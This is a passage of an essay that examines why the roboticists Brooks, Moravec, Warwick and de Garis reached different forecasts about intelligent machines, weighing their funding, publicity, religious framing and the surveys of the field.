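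Selling robots might teach roboticists something that laboratory failures do not, because a customer needs the machine to work every day. Brooks had been in business for about ten years when he wrote his book. In 2002 he told MIT Technology Review that iRobot had just finished three years of tests on a robot that goes down oil wells. Radio cannot reach it and even a thin optical cable is impractical, so if it has a problem it must find its own way back to the surface. The first models on sale would only collect data, and later ones would also adjust the flow of oil.

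No computer of the time could reliably tell a mobile phone from a piece of sushi. Brooks said the trick was to find places, such as oil wells, where a robot could be useful without that ability. Years of looking for such places would make anyone aware of what robots can't do, which probably helps explain why he expected so little of them in the near future.

He was much less cautious about technology he did not sell, such as wireless internet connections for the brain. But direct experience does not always make people cautious. Warwick was just as hopeful about brain implants, even after having an electrode array implanted in his own arm.

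Moravec's career is some evidence against the idea that selling robots made people sceptical. He went into business after writing his books, which seems to have made him say less in public without changing what he believed. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the change in an article for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements. Moravec had told him in an email that building the future left no time for discussing it. Moravec's warehouse-robot company, Seegrid, later went bankrupt, though it recovered. In 2026 he still thought his forecast was broadly on track.

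### Who paid for the work

Funding could have influenced the verdicts if sponsors preferred some forecasts to others. Brooks told MIT Technology Review that the Defense Department supplied 95% of the research funding at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when he became its director, about four and a half years before the interview. He thought this was "just too much, from any perspective". By 2002 the share had fallen to about 65%, and companies were paying for more of the work.

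Brooks's published view did not noticeably change with his sponsors. He predicted a merger in 2000 and again in 2002. An army and a company that wants to put robots in people's homes might both like to hear that robots will stay under control, so it is impossible to tell from the figures whether either influenced him. The companies behind Project Oxygen, a large MIT programme to build computing into everyday surroundings, had more immediate interests. Philips wanted information services for the home, Nokia wanted services to sell through its phones, and Delta Electronics was interested in wall-sized screens.

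The US Office of Naval Research funded Moravec's robots at Carnegie Mellon from 1981, so he and Brooks reached different verdicts although both had military funding. Neither Moravec nor Warwick seems to have published a funding breakdown like Brooks's.

Warwick told Abram about the pressure he was under when he arrived at Reading in 1988 as professor and head of the cybernetics department. The department had only about seven academics and not enough students, so he had to make the course more interesting and bring in research income, which he said required "waving a magic wand". He and a colleague, Costas Goutis, had already won a very large European grant for the Newcastle robot. At Reading he also built links with technology companies.

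A small department that needs students has more to gain from newspaper coverage than a large, well-funded laboratory. Some of the press suspected Warwick of this motive, and Salon quoted the Glasgow Herald's description of him as a "publicity-hungry scientist, out there on the funding stump".

But the need for students does not explain why Warwick's message was frightening, since a cheerful one might have attracted them just as well. Shortly before his Royal Institution lectures in 2000, he did give teachers a cheerful message, telling them that children who got involved with robotics would "steer our existence in new directions" at the most exciting time yet in science.

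### Publicity and the Christmas lectures

According to a profile in Times Higher Education, some scientists called Warwick a "buffoon" when the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas lectures. Michael Faraday started the lectures in 1825 to present science to young people.

The Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, which its committee described as Britain's largest and oldest AI society, made the most formal complaint. Writing on its behalf in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to tell the future much as astrologers use astronomy. He applied the same word to the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that computers would never be intelligent. The committee was therefore objecting to confident forecasts both for and against machine intelligence.

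Colton wrote that most AI researchers did not agree with Warwick's predictions, and that giving him such influence was "a danger to the public perception of science". He also complained that the 1998 implant trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. He said the committee wanted a reasoned debate and did not want to silence Warwick.

Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that the committee had considered, but decided against, complaining to the advertising regulator that the Institution had called Warwick an AI expert. The committee was also thinking about holding a "robots won't rule" conference. Alan Winter, the Institution's director of operations, said that a number of the 28 complaints it had received looked remarkably similar and that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin".

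Susan Greenfield, the head of the Institution, had been more worried. The Register's *Waking up to Warwick* (2000) printed her standard reply to complaints. She promised to look into the matter but said she could not reverse the choice. She added that lecturers often spoke outside their own field, as she had when she lectured on language.

The Register, a technology news site that had been mocking Warwick for about a year, also printed letters from Reading. A former colleague called him a nice man who was embarrassing people with "cybernetics" in their degree titles. A 1997 graduate blamed him for a failed job interview. The interviewer had read several of Warwick's books and was convinced that the degree was science fiction, so the graduate decided to remove "cybernetics" from his CV. The letters are weak evidence because they are anonymous and the site was hostile to Warwick. If they are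 accurate, though, the publicity that helped fill his courses also made the degree less valuable to some graduates.

Warwick replied to the society that "the Christmas lectures are all about exciting kids and people about science". Rayner, who attended all the lectures with his youngest son, wrote to the newspaper that they were balanced and thought-provoking. The Christmas lectures had inspired his own interest in science more than 30 years earlier, and he thought it sad that academics always seemed to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience.

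Warwick explained the criticism less generously, telling The Guardian that putting himself out on a limb had probably made a few people jealous. The Register took the title of its article *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001) from that remark. Jealousy among some critics would not make their arguments wrong. The Register's article quotes Blay Whitby, who compared Warwick to people who strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers before there was any serious science of flight. Whitby thought the public should pay more attention to the serious scientists than to the "tower jumpers".

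The critics were not always right either. Before the second implant, The Register promised to eat its hat if an electrical signal sent to Warwick's arm produced anything but a sharp reflex. The following year he learned to use such signals to judge distance and to control the grip of a robot hand.

Warwick's account suggests that newspapers did at least as much as he did to make him famous. He told Abram that his "publicity machine" in 1998 was his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had nothing to do after her exams. She photocopied some notes about the implant and sent them to newspapers. At about the same time, his group had a computer system that remixed a pop song with four brothers of the singer Elvis Costello. Warwick expected this demonstration of machine creativity to do well, but hardly anyone was interested, while the implant made news around the world.

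If reporters choose the most startling stories, the public will hear mostly startling forecasts, whatever most researchers think. That helps explain why these men became well known, but not why they disagreed, because Moravec's cheerful forecast of human extinction was as startling as Warwick's forecast of slavery or de Garis's forecast of billions of deaths.

Sian Griffiths, reviewing *QI* in Times Higher Education, wondered whether Warwick pushed his argument to "sensational extremes" because he had come to university through an apprenticeship and had little time for the academic establishment. This is a guess, but it fits his response to criticism from other academics, which seems only to have encouraged him.

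### Religion and upbringing

Geraci looks for the explanation in Western culture. He argues that popular books about robots follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, the world is full of evil and suffering, but God will soon defeat evil and establish a new kingdom. People will enter it in new, glorified bodies because their present ones are tainted with sin.

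Geraci finds the same sequence in Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In their account, human bodies hold minds back, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect technology to remove these limits soon, and uploaded minds to live for ever in a world made of computation, where they may even bring back the dead as detailed simulations. Unstoppable technological progress takes the place of God's plan. Geraci calls this "Apocalyptic AI". Almost all its authors reject the God of the Bible, but he thinks the familiar themes of salvation give their books "cultural authority".

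The thesis fits Moravec well, especially the part about escaping from the body. In *Mind Children* he called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Geraci acknowledges that it fits Warwick less well, because Warwick wanted to add computers to the brain and keep the body. It fits de Garis only in part, and Geraci counts Brooks among the sceptics.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise an argument by Beth Singler, another scholar of religion, that anxiety lies at the root of both the hopeful and the fearful views. This is plausible, but if the same anxiety can lead to either view, it can't explain why Moravec ended up hopeful and Warwick fearful.

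The cases of Brooks and de Garis make a broad cultural explanation even harder to support. Both were Australians who started out in pure mathematics, but Brooks expected a peaceful merger and de Garis expected the worst war in history. (De Garis describes his training in the notice for the Lifeboat Foundation interview *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*)

#### Prestige and money

Geraci (2010), in *Apocalyptic AI*, also argues that the religious story promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI. His best examples involve Kurzweil. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and then doubled its spending on the field. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found at a NASA site with money from Google and others, had more than 1,200 applicants for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

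These examples show that important people listened to Kurzweil, but not that the story attracted funding for robotics. Congress also had ordinary scientific and commercial reasons to fund nanotechnology. Geraci himself writes that most Western robotics research does not and cannot depend on such promises. As for prestige, Warwick's forecasts brought him a wide audience but damaged his reputation with many of his colleagues.

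Geraci found little open enthusiasm for Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims when he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and many people there told him they had never discussed the claims before. Many of the older staff knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction. People may have been reluctant to discuss a former colleague's religion-like beliefs with a visiting scholar of religion. But if these ideas had been an important source of money or standing there, the staff would probably have talked about them more.

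#### The contrast with Japan

Geraci uses Japan to show that attitudes to robots can vary with religious background. In Shinto, sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and things people make. When Japanese factories installed early industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed ceremonies and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate the emperor's accession, and some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha.

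In such a culture, a robot can have a spiritual place without anyone having to leave their body to join it. But Geraci warns against overinterpreting Mori's remark. In Mori's Buddhism everything has buddha-nature, and Mori said no one could be sure that a robot would ever become conscious.

The examples concern how people welcomed robots, and most of them involve machines that nobody thought intelligent. A proper test of the explanation would compare what Japanese and Western roboticists expected from machines more intelligent than people. Geraci calls such work "tentative first steps" that need considerably more data.

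De Garis produced the most violent forecast of the four despite his eight years in Japan. Nason (2007) brings up those years when interviewing him in *Hugo de Garis*. Working in Japan was evidently not enough to reassure him, but he arrived as an adult, so his case is only weak evidence about the effects of a Japanese upbringing.

#### Objections to the thesis

Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson call the criticism powerful. It applies well to Warwick, because his predictions that machines would enslave people and that cyborgs would treat everyone else as a subspecies draw more on conquest than on the Book of Revelation.

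A forecast can also resemble a religious prophecy and still be right. Geraci's 2010 article mostly sets accuracy aside, but by about 2018 he was treating the resemblance as a reason for doubt. He wrote for CenSAMM that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true, and that Moravec's looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. He conceded that engineers, unlike prophets, can point to measurable progress. That progress has since brought AI much closer to human intelligence and ahead of most people in many tasks, while uploading remains speculative. Both predictions belonged to the same religious-looking story, so the resemblance to religion did not indicate which would prove more accurate.

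#### An operation in Warwick's family

Warwick attributes his interest in the brain to illness in his family, not to religion or robots. He told Abram that his father developed agoraphobia so severe that he could not leave a room. When Warwick was about eight, surgeons drilled two holes in his father's head and cut out some brain tissue. His father had a bit of a temper for a while, but then would go anywhere and talk to anybody. Warwick concluded that "small changes to the human body can make big changes to who you are". His grandfather had Parkinson's disease, which doctors can now treat with electrical signals in the brain.

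The brain surgery that gave Warwick his father back explains his remedy better than anything his robots did. A boy who saw that recovery had good reason to grow up hopeful about changing brains. However, Warwick told the story in 2019, long after his implants, and people often pick out early events that fit how their lives turned out. The story also doesn't explain why he feared machines.

### Why Warwick and de Garis kept building

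In 2019 Abram asked Warwick whether there was a mechanism for ensuring things turned out well. Warwick paused and said he didn't know of one, beyond being aware of the danger and not dismissing it. He hoped people would not be stupid enough to build defence systems that looked after themselves without human involvement.

He was much surer about why science was worth doing. He said it should be fun, and called scientists "mini science fiction writers" who imagine that something is possible and then try to show that it is. In 2002 the hospital offered him a white plastic cover for the electronics on his arm, but he thought it looked horrible and had a digital artist make a science-fiction gauntlet instead.

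Brooks gave MIT Technology Review a similar reason for his own career. He had built his first computer at ten, and he said all his later work was linked by "the excitement of building something new" that could do what normally takes some intelligence. Unlike Brooks, Warwick feared intelligent machines, but both men enjoyed building them for much the same reason.

For de Garis that pleasure was closer to worship, and he also felt guilty. In an essay on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he called himself "part of the problem" and wrote that a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work. Warning people was better than keeping quiet, but he left them to decide whether to stop the work when he could have started by stopping his own.

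*Hugo de Garis*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, compares de Garis with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, two computer scientists who had also warned about technology. It calls de Garis's contradictions far worse than theirs because he was building artificial brains while telling people that such brains might destroy the world, whereas Joy and Lanier were working on things only indirectly related to the dangers they described.

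A researcher in this position can argue that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. Imagine that 200 equally productive groups would take 40 years to build a dangerous machine, and that one of them gives up. If progress depends only on the total effort, the work now takes

*40 × 200/199 ≈ 40.2 years*,

which is a delay of about ten weeks. Few people would abandon a career for that. But if all 200 groups reason in the same way, none of them stops. This is why an agreement between governments, like the treaty Warwick once proposed, makes more sense than waiting for individuals to resign.

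De Garis could not easily use this excuse, because he called himself "the planet's pioneering brain builder". If he really was far ahead of everyone else, his stopping would have mattered. His machines never produced a working artificial brain, so he could truthfully have said that his own work was not very dangerous. That would have been a better defence than the ones he gave, but he would have had to give up his claim to be a pioneer.

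### What other roboticists thought

Four outspoken authors are not a representative sample of roboticists, most of whom published nothing on the question, some deliberately. Colton wrote that his society's committee refrained from long-term predictions to discourage people such as Warwick. The committee claimed to speak for most AI researchers and may well have been right, but Colton cited no survey.

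Other researchers kept quiet because they feared for their reputations, a reasonable fear after what happened to Warwick. For Business Insider's undated article *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, a reporter asked well-known people in robotics about a robot takeover. Four declined to talk. A fifth said anonymously that people in the field feared for their credibility and thought the topic had already been explained enough.

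The people who did talk to Business Insider disagreed. Frank Tobe, who edited a business publication about robots, wanted limits on what future robots could do. Andra Keay of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics did not expect a head-on conflict, but thought machines might profoundly change how people live. Jorge Heraud, who ran a company that made farm robots, said there was nothing to worry about "for a long while". Those who did not talk could have held any of these views.

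The 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report gives a slightly broader picture. Geraci found that most of its contributors thought a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all expected this to take centuries. Only two essays favoured the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon and rapidly surpass ours. The magazine went to more than 385,000 professionals, but its editors chose the contributors, who also included philosophers and economists. The contributors' estimates already look much too late for many kinds of intellectual work.

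Geraci also surveyed robotics hobbyists, mainly through the website robots.net. He found that 30% had read at least one book of the kind he calls Apocalyptic AI, and that Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. People who had read such books were probably more likely to answer a survey about them. If they were three times as likely, a true share of only 12.5% would be enough to produce his result:

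*(3 × 12.5) ÷ (3 × 12.5 + 87.5) = 30%*.

Having read a book is not the same as agreeing with it, either.

Geraci had the impression that belief in the Singularity was more common among AI researchers than among roboticists. He quotes Lanier's complaint that books about it were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in an evangelical bookshop. If Geraci is right, this supports the idea that working with physical machines makes people more cautious. But Lanier was joking about his colleagues, and neither he nor Geraci had counted believers in the two fields. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative group of roboticists at the time to find out whether they agreed with Moravec, Warwick, Brooks or de Garis, or thought about the question at all.
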